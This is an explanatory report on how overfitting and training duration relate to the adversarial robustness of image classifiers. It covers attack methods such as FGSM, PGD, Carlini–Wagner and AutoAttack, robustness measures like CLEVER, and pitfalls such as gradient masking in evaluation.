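# Overfitting, training duration and the adversarial robustness of image classifiers

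## What do overfitting, training duration and adversarial robustness mean?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". The classifiers in this report are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by working through labelled pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has slightly altered on purpose to make the network give the wrong label. Under the definition in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), the original and altered pictures can look identical to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported this weakness in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Adversarial robustness is a network's resistance to adversarial examples.

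During training, a network goes over the same pictures many times. It may eventually start to fit the peculiarities of those pictures at the expense of accuracy on new ones, which people loosely call overfitting. Published studies disagree about whether overfitting makes a network easier or harder to fool. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "overfitting" refers to several different events and "robust" means little unless the attack is specified.

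### From pixels to a wrong answer

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. A 32 by 32 colour picture has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so 3,072 numbers in all. The network multiplies these by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function and repeats this over many layers. The last layer produces one number for each class, called the score or logit, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities.

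In *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph of a pig that a network labels "pig" with 91% probability. They then add a pattern of noise multiplied by 0.005. The photograph still shows a pig, but the network now labels it "airliner" with 99% probability.

The loss measures how bad an answer is, given the correct label. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss is about 0.09 for the untouched pig and at least 4.6 for the altered one, because "airliner" leaves at most 1% for "pig". Another measure is the logit margin, which uses the scores before the softmax. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative when the network's answer is wrong. The margin is at least 2.3 for the untouched pig and −4.6 or lower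 for the altered one.

Training computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss, and then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, describe an attack as much the same calculation, except that the attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

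The noise in the pig example is therefore not random, and random noise of the same size seldom does any harm. To see why, suppose that a score is the sum of 3,072 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and that the attacker may move each value (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 8/255, or about 0.03. If the attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, the small effects add up and the score shifts by 9.6. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.17. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed that real networks are close enough to such a sum for small changes to add up in the same way. Mądry and colleagues call this one hypothesis about the cause, which seems right.

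### How large is a small change?

Any statement about robustness needs a measure of how much the attacker changed. Three measures, called norms, are in common use. The L0 norm counts the values that changed. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the change, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Take a picture of three grey pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, and three ways of altering it:

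| Change to the three pixels | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| (4, 4, −4) | 3 | 6.9 | 4 |
| (0, 9, 0) | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Which change is the smallest depends on the norm. By L0 it is the last row, by L2 the first, and by L-infinity the first two rows tie. (In colour pictures one also has to say whether L0 counts pixels or separate colour values.)

A perturbation budget is the largest change that an attack may make, measured in a stated norm. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. There is no simple conversion between budgets in different norms. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses both an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 128/255, or about 0.5, on the same 32-by-32 pictures. An attack that changed every value by the full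 L-infinity budget would have an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

For a given norm and budget, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under attack, and robust error is the share it misclassifies. Robustness can also be measured for each image by the minimal perturbation, the smallest change that alters the network's prediction. Neither measure covers everything that might fool a classifier. Mądry and colleagues point out that small rotations and shifts fall outside these norms, although a person would hardly notice them.

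### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training uses unmodified images. It looks for weights that make the total loss over the training set as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for a training image, $y_i$ for its correct label, $f_\theta$ for the network and $\ell$ for the loss. The procedure takes a small batch of images, computes the gradient, moves the weights by a step whose size depends on the learning rate, and goes on to the next batch. An epoch is one pass through the training set. A snapshot is a copy of the weights saved during training.

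There is no attacker anywhere in this objective. Mądry and colleagues conclude that nobody should be surprised when the resulting networks turn out to be vulnerable, since training optimised them for something else. Adversarial training puts the attacker in:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\delta_i \in \Delta} \; \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), y_i)$$

The symbol $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of image $x_i$, and $\Delta$ is the set of all perturbations within the budget. The goal is to find the weights that minimize the total loss when every training image carries the worst perturbation in $\Delta$. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training.

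In practice the two alternate. For each batch, the procedure searches for the worst perturbation of each image against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. It repeats the search at every step because the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones after the weights change. The justification for this update is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case input. As Mądry and colleagues note, the theorem assumes a convexity that deep networks lack, so here it is a guide rather than a proof. The inner search is also approximate, so the network trains against the perturbations the attack finds, which may not be the worst ones.

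Adversarial training still has a large effect. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports robust accuracy of 3.5% after standard training and 45.8% after adversarial training. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%.

### Fresh and transferred attacks

An attacker computes a perturbation against a particular set of weights, which may differ from the weights being tested. In a fresh attack, the attacker has the snapshot being tested and can use its gradients. In a transferred attack, the attacker uses adversarial images computed against a different snapshot or network.

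Adversarial perturbations transfer surprisingly well between networks. Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one network could fool a second one trained on a different subset of the data. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) states that perturbations often transfer to networks with a different architecture, and even to networks trained on other datasets.

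But often is not always, and the two kinds of attack answer different questions. Write $\theta_t$ for the weights under test and $\delta_s$ for a perturbation that someone made, within the same budget, for other weights $\theta_s$. Then

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(f_{\theta_t}(x+\delta), y) \;\geq\; \ell(f_{\theta_t}(x+\delta_s), y)$$

simply because $\delta_s$ is one of the perturbations over which the left-hand side takes its maximum. A transferred attack that succeeds proves that the network is vulnerable at that image. One that fails leaves open whether some other perturbation of the same size would have worked. This matters a good deal for studies that follow one network through training, where it is tempting to make the adversarial images once and try them on every snapshot.

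### Long training, interpolation and two kinds of overfitting

Writers on this subject tend to conflate four things. The number of training steps is how many times the training procedure updated the weights. Interpolation means that the network fits the training labels with zero or nearly zero error. In heavy overfitting, training accuracy keeps rising while accuracy on unseen images falls. Robust overfitting occurs in adversarial training when robust error rises on test images while it keeps falling on training images.

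A network with too few weights may never interpolate its training data, however long it trains. Mądry and colleagues describe small networks that failed to learn a meaningful boundary between the classes when trained against a strong attack.

Interpolation without heavy overfitting is nearly the norm in modern practice. According to Rice and colleagues, a hallmark of deep learning is that networks can reach zero training error, in effect memorising the training set, with no visible harm to their accuracy on new images. Test performance usually keeps improving after that point, so practitioners of standard training tend to train for as long as they can.

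A network can overfit heavily without interpolating its training data or training for long. If training accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while accuracy on unseen images falls from 65% to 60%, the network is overfitting heavily even though it still misclassifies a tenth of its training images. A high learning rate can cause such a decline within a few epochs.

The term robust overfitting comes from Rice and colleagues, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) still uses it in the same sense. In Rice and colleagues' main example, on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, robust test error fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Standard training cannot show robust overfitting, however long it lasts, because it does not minimize robust training error.

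Robust overfitting can also occur without heavy overfitting, since robust overfitting concerns attacked images and heavy overfitting concerns ordinary ones. A network can classify ordinary images well and still do badly under attack. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports a network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set completely even under attack, but reached only 47% robust accuracy on the test set. Its accuracy on unmodified test images was about 87%. (The paper prints the 87% as an error rate, but its argument makes sense only if the figure is an accuracy.) This gap between training and test accuracy at one moment is not enough to show robust overfitting, which requires robust test error to rise as training continues.

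In theory, a network can fit the attacked training images and still be robust on new ones. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that infinitely many networks have an arbitrarily small adversarial training error and still classify new images robustly, under conditions on the data's quality and separation and on the size of the perturbation. The proof constructs such networks, so it does not establish that ordinary training would produce one.

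### CIFAR-10 and STL-10

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, and one direct comparison of training with and without overfitting also used a second dataset, STL-10.

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 labelled colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, taken from a larger collection called 80 million tiny images. The 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images are each divided equally among ten classes.

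STL-10 is modelled on CIFAR-10 but has larger images and fewer labelled training examples. According to Coates, Lee and Ng, in *Stanford STL-10 Image Dataset*, its images measure 96 by 96 pixels, which makes 27,648 values per image, nine times as many as in CIFAR-10. Each class has 500 labelled training images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 figure, and 800 test images. TensorFlow's catalogue of datasets confirms the totals of 5,000 and 8,000. A further 100,000 unlabelled images allow a system to learn what pictures look like in general before training on the labelled ones. They come from a broader mix that includes bears, rabbits, trains and buses. All the images come from ImageNet, a much larger labelled collection.

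CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine classes: airplane, bird, car ("automobile" in CIFAR-10), cat, deer, dog, horse, ship and truck. The tenth is frog in CIFAR-10 and monkey in STL-10. The datasets are less interchangeable than they look from their class lists, because they differ greatly in image size and number of labels.

### The dispute

One line of work, going back to Deniz, Vallez and Bueno (2019), holds that overfitting protects a network against adversarial attack. In *Adversarial Examples are a Manifestation of the Fitting-Generalization Trade-off*, they argue that adversarial examples arise from an unavoidable tension in machine learning between fitting the training samples and generalising to new ones, and they support this with experiments that measure how robustness varies with the degree of fitting. If they are right, a network that fits its training data more closely loses accuracy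 on new images but gains some resistance to attack. They count only adversarial examples made from images that the classifier already recognises correctly. This restriction is reasonable, but a heavily overfitted network recognises fewer new images, and the count excludes those ordinary mistakes.

Rice and colleagues find that overfitting during adversarial training makes networks much more vulnerable to attack on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. They also say that in standard training, fitting the training set does little harm to accuracy on unmodified images. How it affects robustness under standard training remains an open question.

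*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) takes a third position, that the two properties have little to do with each other. Its experiments changed test error by varying the amount of training data. The success rate of attacks barely changed with test error, except under adversarial training, where the two were clearly related. The paper also objects, fairly, that earlier evidence for a trade-off came from comparing models with different architectures and training strategies, so many things varied at once. But adding data and training for longer are different ways of changing test error, and independence under the first may not hold for a single network that overfits as training continues.

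## How is a classifier's robustness measured?

Robust accuracy and the minimal perturbation both depend on the worst change an attacker could make, which nobody can compute exactly for a network of realistic size. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that an exact check of one input can take a few hours even for a network with a few hundred neurons. Researchers therefore usually run an attack and report its result, which depends on the attack as well as on the network.

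### Attacks with a fixed budget

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the L-infinity budget, and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient by +1, −1 or 0. Every colour value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a weighted sum of the pixel values, no other change within the budget would raise it more. Real losses curve, so the gradient at the original image may poorly predict how the loss changes over the full step. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to find the closest adversarial example. They give it in a targeted form, in which the attacker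 picks a wrong class and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that class.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\eta$. The projection $P$ moves any value outside the budget or the valid colour range back to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a colour value pushed upward at every step reaches its limit after four steps and stays there. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can come back down, unlike in FGSM, which takes only one step. The search may start at the original image or at a random point within the budget. For an L2 budget, each step usually uses the gradient scaled to a fixed length instead of the gradient's signs.

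PGD is also the usual way to approximate the inner maximum in adversarial training. But Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, often well below the best value another method can reach. Running PGD for a thousand steps may therefore measure robustness little better than running it for fifty.

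### Attacks that look for the smallest change

The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) has no budget. Its best-known version looks for the smallest L2 change that makes the network answer with a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The first term keeps the change small. With $\kappa = 0$, the second term is positive until class $t$ has the highest score and zero after that. A larger $\kappa$ pushes the attack toward a more confident mistake.

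The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. In a test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1 it always succeeded, but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for a good $c$ by repeatedly halving an interval. When they compared versions of the attack, they tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target class, compared with one step for FGSM. To keep pixel values valid, the attack writes each one as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and adjusts $w$. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer can run the attack for every wrong class and keep the result with the smallest change.

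Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for $g$. The worst, the cross-entropy loss that earlier work had used most, produced changes about three times as large as the best. They attribute this to the probability of the target class, which hardly moves near the original image and then rises steeply near the boundary, so no single $c$ suits the whole path. The target class's logit, by contrast, changes almost linearly.

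DeepFool, another attack that seeks the minimal L2 perturbation, rests on a simple estimate that will come up repeatedly. Let $m(x)$ be the logit margin of a correctly classified image. The network's answer changes where the margin reaches zero. For a small change $\delta$,

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \nabla m(x) \cdot \delta$$

The shortest L2 change that brings the right-hand side to zero points straight down the gradient:

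$$\delta = -\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla m(x), \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_2}$$

The L2 distance to the decision boundary is roughly the logit margin divided by the L2 norm of the margin's gradient. Distances in other norms use the same margin but a different norm of the gradient. For L-infinity distance, it is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For example, if the margin is 4 and the gradient has 3,072 entries of +0.1 or −0.1, the L2 norm is about 5.5 and the L1 norm is about 307. The boundary is then at an L2 distance of about 0.72, or an L-infinity distance of about 0.013, a little over 3/255.

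With ten classes there are nine possible boundaries, and the nearest may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. A lower-scoring class may have a nearer boundary if its score catches up faster as the image changes. Carlini and Wagner describe DeepFool as solving the problem as though the network were linear, taking a step towards that solution, and repeating the process until the label changes. It is untargeted and requires much less computation than CW because it has no constant to tune.

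### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a fixed sequence of four attacks with a fixed budget. Croce and Hein assembled it so that the result would not depend on an evaluator's choice of settings. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The first step size is twice the budget. At set checkpoints the attack halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point so far. One of the two runs maximises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which in its basic version is

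$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the logit margin, and $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction, using a linear approximation to the decision boundary, much like DeepFool. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. It needs the network's scores but not its gradients.

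Croce and Hein ran the sequence of attacks on 49 published networks whose developers had claimed some robustness. They measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one network, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under the DLR attack.

On this evidence, every attack in the sequence is needed. In its worst case, cross-entropy fell short of the best single attack by 89 points, Square Attack by 70, FAB by 59 and DLR by just under 12. These results date from 2020, but the practice has continued. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the AutoAttack result for each network. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it also gives the best known accuracy, in case another attack has done better.

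### Why every attack gives only an upper bound

What holds for transferred attacks holds for fresh ones as well: a failure leaves open whether a better attack would have succeeded. The robust accuracy that an attack measures is therefore at least as high as the true one:

$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{measured robust accuracy}$$

The distance an attack finds is also an upper bound. If CW finds an adversarial image at an L2 distance of 0.3, the minimal perturbation is 0.3 or less. The measured attack success rate is instead a lower bound on the best rate achievable on those images within the budget.

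The bound can be very loose, as it was for one of the 49 networks. This network classified 79.3% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its published robust accuracy was 52.4%. FAB found no adversarial images, which left the figure at 79.3%. Used alone, the cross-entropy attack lowered it to 40.0%, DLR to 32.3% and Square Attack to 20.4%. All four together lowered it to 18.5%, because they succeeded on partly different images. Croce and Hein then gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten random restarts, and the figure fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so even the full sequence's result had been far too high.

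An attack gives an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, while a proof gives a lower bound, and the two are occasionally close. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points. Such proofs usually require networks trained for the purpose. For the ordinary networks in studies of overfitting, the attack's upper bound is generally the only bound available.

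### Turning distances into a single figure

Even with the exact minimal perturbation of every test image, there are several ways to summarise these distances, and they can rank networks differently. The following example has two networks and ten images. An image that a network already misclassifies has a minimal perturbation of zero, since the attacker does not have to change anything.

| | Network A | Network B |
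|---|---|---|
| Minimal perturbations, in steps of 1/255 | 0, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 7, 9, 12, 14, 16 |
| Accuracy on unmodified images | 90% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 50% | 40% |
| Attack success rate, all images | 50% | 60% |
| Attack success rate, correctly classified images | 44% | 20% |
| Median perturbation, all images | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Median perturbation, correctly classified images | 9 | 12 |

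Network A is more robust if one counts all ten images, and B is more robust if one leaves out the images that each network got wrong to begin with. Both calculations are correct. They are linked by a simple identity:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate on correctly classified images})$$

Deniz, Vallez and Bueno leave out images that a network misclassifies before the attack, so the two networks are tested on different images. B keeps only five, and these may be the easy ones. If overfitting makes a network misclassify the images it was most easily fooled on, the attack's success rate on the remaining images falls even though no image has become harder to attack. A study that reports this rate should therefore also report accuracy on unmodified images, or compare the networks on images that both classify correctly.

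The ranking also depends on the budget. At 12/255, A has a robust accuracy of zero and B still has 20%, so the ranking flips even with all images included. The median does not require choosing a budget. Calculated over all images, it is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to about one half. Unlike the mean, it remains well defined when the attack finds no adversarial example for a minority of images.

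An attack that seeks minimal perturbations can measure both the median distance and robust accuracy at every budget in one run. Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, choose attack settings by the median distance, then calculate robust accuracy at each budget by counting how many distances exceed it. AutoAttack needs a separate run for each budget. The success rate of an attack without a budget carries almost no information about robustness. CW succeeded on 100% of images against the networks that Carlini and Wagner tested, so the networks have to be compared by how large the changes had to be.

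Empirical robustness is another average of distances. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a widely available software library, defines it as

$$\mathrm{ER} = \text{average of } \frac{\|x' - x\|}{\|x\|} \text{ over the successful attacks}$$

where $x$ is an original image and $x'$ its attacked version. Only images on which the attack changed the network's answer enter the average. Each distance is relative to the size of the image itself, so the same change counts for less in a bright picture than in a dark one.

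Averaging over successes alone can make a network look more robust when the attack is better. If a weak attack on Network A found only the changes of 3, 4 and 5 steps, the average would be 4 steps (ignoring the division by image size). A perfect attack would find all nine changes, and the average would rise to 7.7. FGSM with one fixed budget makes nearly every change the same size, so with that attack the measure is informative only if the evaluator tries increasing budgets and records the first that works.

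### CLEVER and loss sensitivity

Some measures avoid attacks altogether. The best known is CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, from Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It starts from the margin-over-gradient estimate and tries to make it safe. The estimate uses the gradient at the image itself, and the margin may fall much faster a short distance away. Suppose instead that $L$ is the largest norm the gradient reaches anywhere within a radius $R$ of the image. Then the margin cannot fall by more than $L$ per unit of distance:

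$$m(x+\delta) \;\ge\; m(x) - L\,\|\delta\| \qquad \text{for } \|\delta\| \le R$$

The right-hand side stays positive as long as the change is smaller than $m(x)/L$, so no adversarial image can exist within that distance. With several classes, the guaranteed distance is the smallest of the ratios computed for each wrong class. If the margin is 4 and the gradient norm at the image is 2, the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is 2. If the norm rises as high as 8 somewhere in the neighbourhood, the guaranteed distance is only 0.5.

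If $L$ were known, this would be a true lower bound, which attacks cannot provide. CLEVER estimates $L$. It draws 1,024 random points within the radius, computes the gradient norm at each and keeps the largest, then repeats this 500 times. The 500 maxima should follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, so the algorithm fits one to them and uses its upper end as $L$. The score is the smaller of $m(x)/L$ and $R$, so a score equal to $R$ means only that the calculation has hit its ceiling. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still presents the method in essentially this form.

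The scores are often below the distances of known adversarial images, as lower bounds should be. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Weng and colleagues report an average L2 score of 0.072, while the changes that CW found averaged 0.195. But some scores are wrong as lower bounds because they exceed the distance of a known adversarial image. For Inception-v3, a large network for ImageNet pictures, this happened with the L2 score in 15% to 25% of cases, depending on the target class. For a simpler CIFAR-10 network, with the easiest wrong class as the target, the average score was 0.599, above the average CW distance of 0.262.

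One possible reason is that the random sample includes few points close to the image, where the steep places that matter may be. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface. With the radius of 5 that Weng and colleagues used, almost every sampled point is therefore about 5 units from the image in L2 distance, whereas the nearest adversarial images were a few tenths of a unit away.

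*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) raised the more basic objection that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial images, although such images still exist nearby. The gradients may be too small or too noisy, or they may point the wrong way. Goodfellow's example is a vulnerable network with a staircase function in front of it that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. Rounding hardly changes the picture, so the network remains vulnerable. But the staircase function is flat almost everywhere, so all the sampled gradients are zero, and CLEVER treats the network as constant and therefore extremely robust.

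CLEVER assumes a function without jumps, but Goodfellow's objection also applies to continuous functions. He replaces each jump with a very steep, narrow ramp, which makes the function continuous, and random points still almost never land on a ramp. He adds that rounding in a computer can have the same effect even if nobody deliberately built a staircase function, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

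In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it, and that sampling many points helps it escape small regions with misleading gradients. For staircases they used a known method, backward pass differentiable approximation. The program applies the rounding when it computes the network's scores but ignores it when it computes gradients, because the rounded picture is almost the same as the original. They tested this on 100 ImageNet pictures with two rounding-type defences. For the easiest target class, the defences no longer inflated the score, which averaged 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

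The reply deals with masking that the evaluator knows about, which Goodfellow had already conceded might be manageable, but not with silent failures inside the network. Using logits helps with saturation in the softmax but not in earlier layers, and someone must first identify the saturated layer. CLEVER is best treated as an additional indicator, and a high score as a reason to run a stronger attack.

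Loss sensitivity is simpler. It is the average L2 norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels:

$$\mathrm{LS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)\|_2$$

A large loss sensitivity means that small changes to the pixels can alter the loss quickly. Unlike the margin-over-gradient estimate, this measure leaves out how far the image is from the boundary. The direct comparison on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 includes all three measures (empirical robustness, CLEVER and loss sensitivity), which need not agree.

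### Why very confident networks are hard to test

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the logit margin $m$, and its gradient is easy to write down:

$$\ell = \ln(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \nabla_x \ell = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_x m$$

The gradient of the margin says which way the boundary lies. The loss gradient points in exactly the opposite direction to it, which is what an attacker who wants to raise the loss needs, but the factor in front shrinks very fast as the network becomes more confident:

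| Logit margin | Factor $1/(1+e^m)$ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |

The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵. At a margin of 110, the computer therefore rounds the factor to zero, which makes the gradient zero too. FGSM and PGD use the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so they leave the image unchanged. The attack fails, and the evaluator records the image as robust.

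At a margin of 20, the signs of the gradient are still correct in principle, so FGSM and PGD should work, although an attack whose steps are proportional to the raw gradient would barely change the image. In practice, rounding can cause errors at smaller margins. A common way to compute the gradient multiplies one part of it by the probability of the correct class minus one. In 32-bit arithmetic, that probability rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, so this part becomes zero while the other remains, and the gradient's direction is wrong.

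None of this measures the distance to the decision boundary. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 shrinks the loss gradient to nearly zero but leaves every prediction and every minimal perturbation unchanged. The margin and its gradient both grow by a factor of 100, so their ratio stays the same.

Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.3% of unmodified images correctly. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%, so the network appeared almost immune to attack. The full AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 40.2%. In a separate test on the same network, nearly all entries of the gradient were exactly zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

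Defensive distillation, an older defence, divides the logits by a constant during training, which encourages the network to produce larger logits, and then drops the division. It appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack to shrink the logits again before the softmax, made two other small changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images.

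CW, DeepFool and FAB still work on highly confident networks because they use differences between logits, which keep a useful gradient however close the probability is to 1. The DLR loss also divides by another difference of logits, which removes the effect of their overall scale. The plain logit difference still depends on that scale, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too. Over the networks they tested, the logit difference was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Square Attack uses no gradients, so vanishing gradients do not affect it.

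Even the cross-entropy loss works if the attack is targeted. The loss for the wrong class is $\ln(1+e^{m})$, and its gradient has the factor $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which is close to 1 for a confident network. This probably explains the finding in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) that simple targeted gradient attacks also defeat defensive distillation, and do so because they are targeted rather than sophisticated.

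Loss sensitivity has the same problem as the cross-entropy attacks. In a two-class network, the loss gradient is the margin gradient multiplied by the probability assigned to the wrong class. If the margin is 1 and its gradient has norm 2, the boundary is about 0.5 away and the loss gradient has norm 0.54. A second network with all logits 20 times as large has a margin of 20 and a margin gradient of norm 40. Its boundary is exactly as far away, but its loss gradient has a norm of about 0.00000008. On an image that the second network misclassifies with a margin of −20, the probability assigned to the wrong class is nearly 1 and the loss gradient has a norm of about 40. A confident network's average loss sensitivity therefore largely reflects the images it gets wrong.

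Long standard training can push networks toward gradient masking. Once a network fits every training label, multiplying all its logits by a number above one lowers the loss on every training image without changing any prediction, so training can keep increasing the margins. A cross-entropy attack may then succeed less often as training continues, and measured robust accuracy will rise even though the network is no more robust. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree, which fits this gradual failure.

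### Checks for a sound evaluation

The easiest check is to run the attack for more steps. If robust accuracy keeps falling as the number of steps grows, the earlier figure was too high. A flat curve doesn't rule this out, because PGD can also level off when the step size is poor, so the evaluator should vary the step size as well or use Auto-PGD. Across the L-infinity networks in Croce and Hein's comparison, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss gave an average robust accuracy of 48.5%. The best fixed step size gave 50.5% with the same loss and 54.8% with cross-entropy.

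Random restarts help because a search can get stuck where every small step makes things worse for the attacker. The only published figure that AutoAttack did not improve on came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of it with much less computation.

The attack's loss should not depend on the scale of the logits. This seems the most important requirement on the list for studies of overfitting, because confidence changes during training. Floris and colleagues tried many settings of a minimal-perturbation attack on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 images. With a loss based on logits, the best setting gave an average robust accuracy of 64% at 8/255, the same as AutoAttack. With cross-entropy, the averages ranged from 83% to 96%, depending on the optimiser and the step-size schedule. Reporting typical logit margins next to robust accuracy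 also helps readers see whether an apparent gain in robustness coincides with a rise in confidence.

A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack is a more general test for gradient masking. An attacker with access to the gradients has strictly more information and should do at least as well. If the gradient-free attack does better, something is wrong with the gradients or with the way the other attack uses them. A worse result from the gradient-free attack is weaker evidence that the gradients are sound, because a random search may fail for lack of queries.

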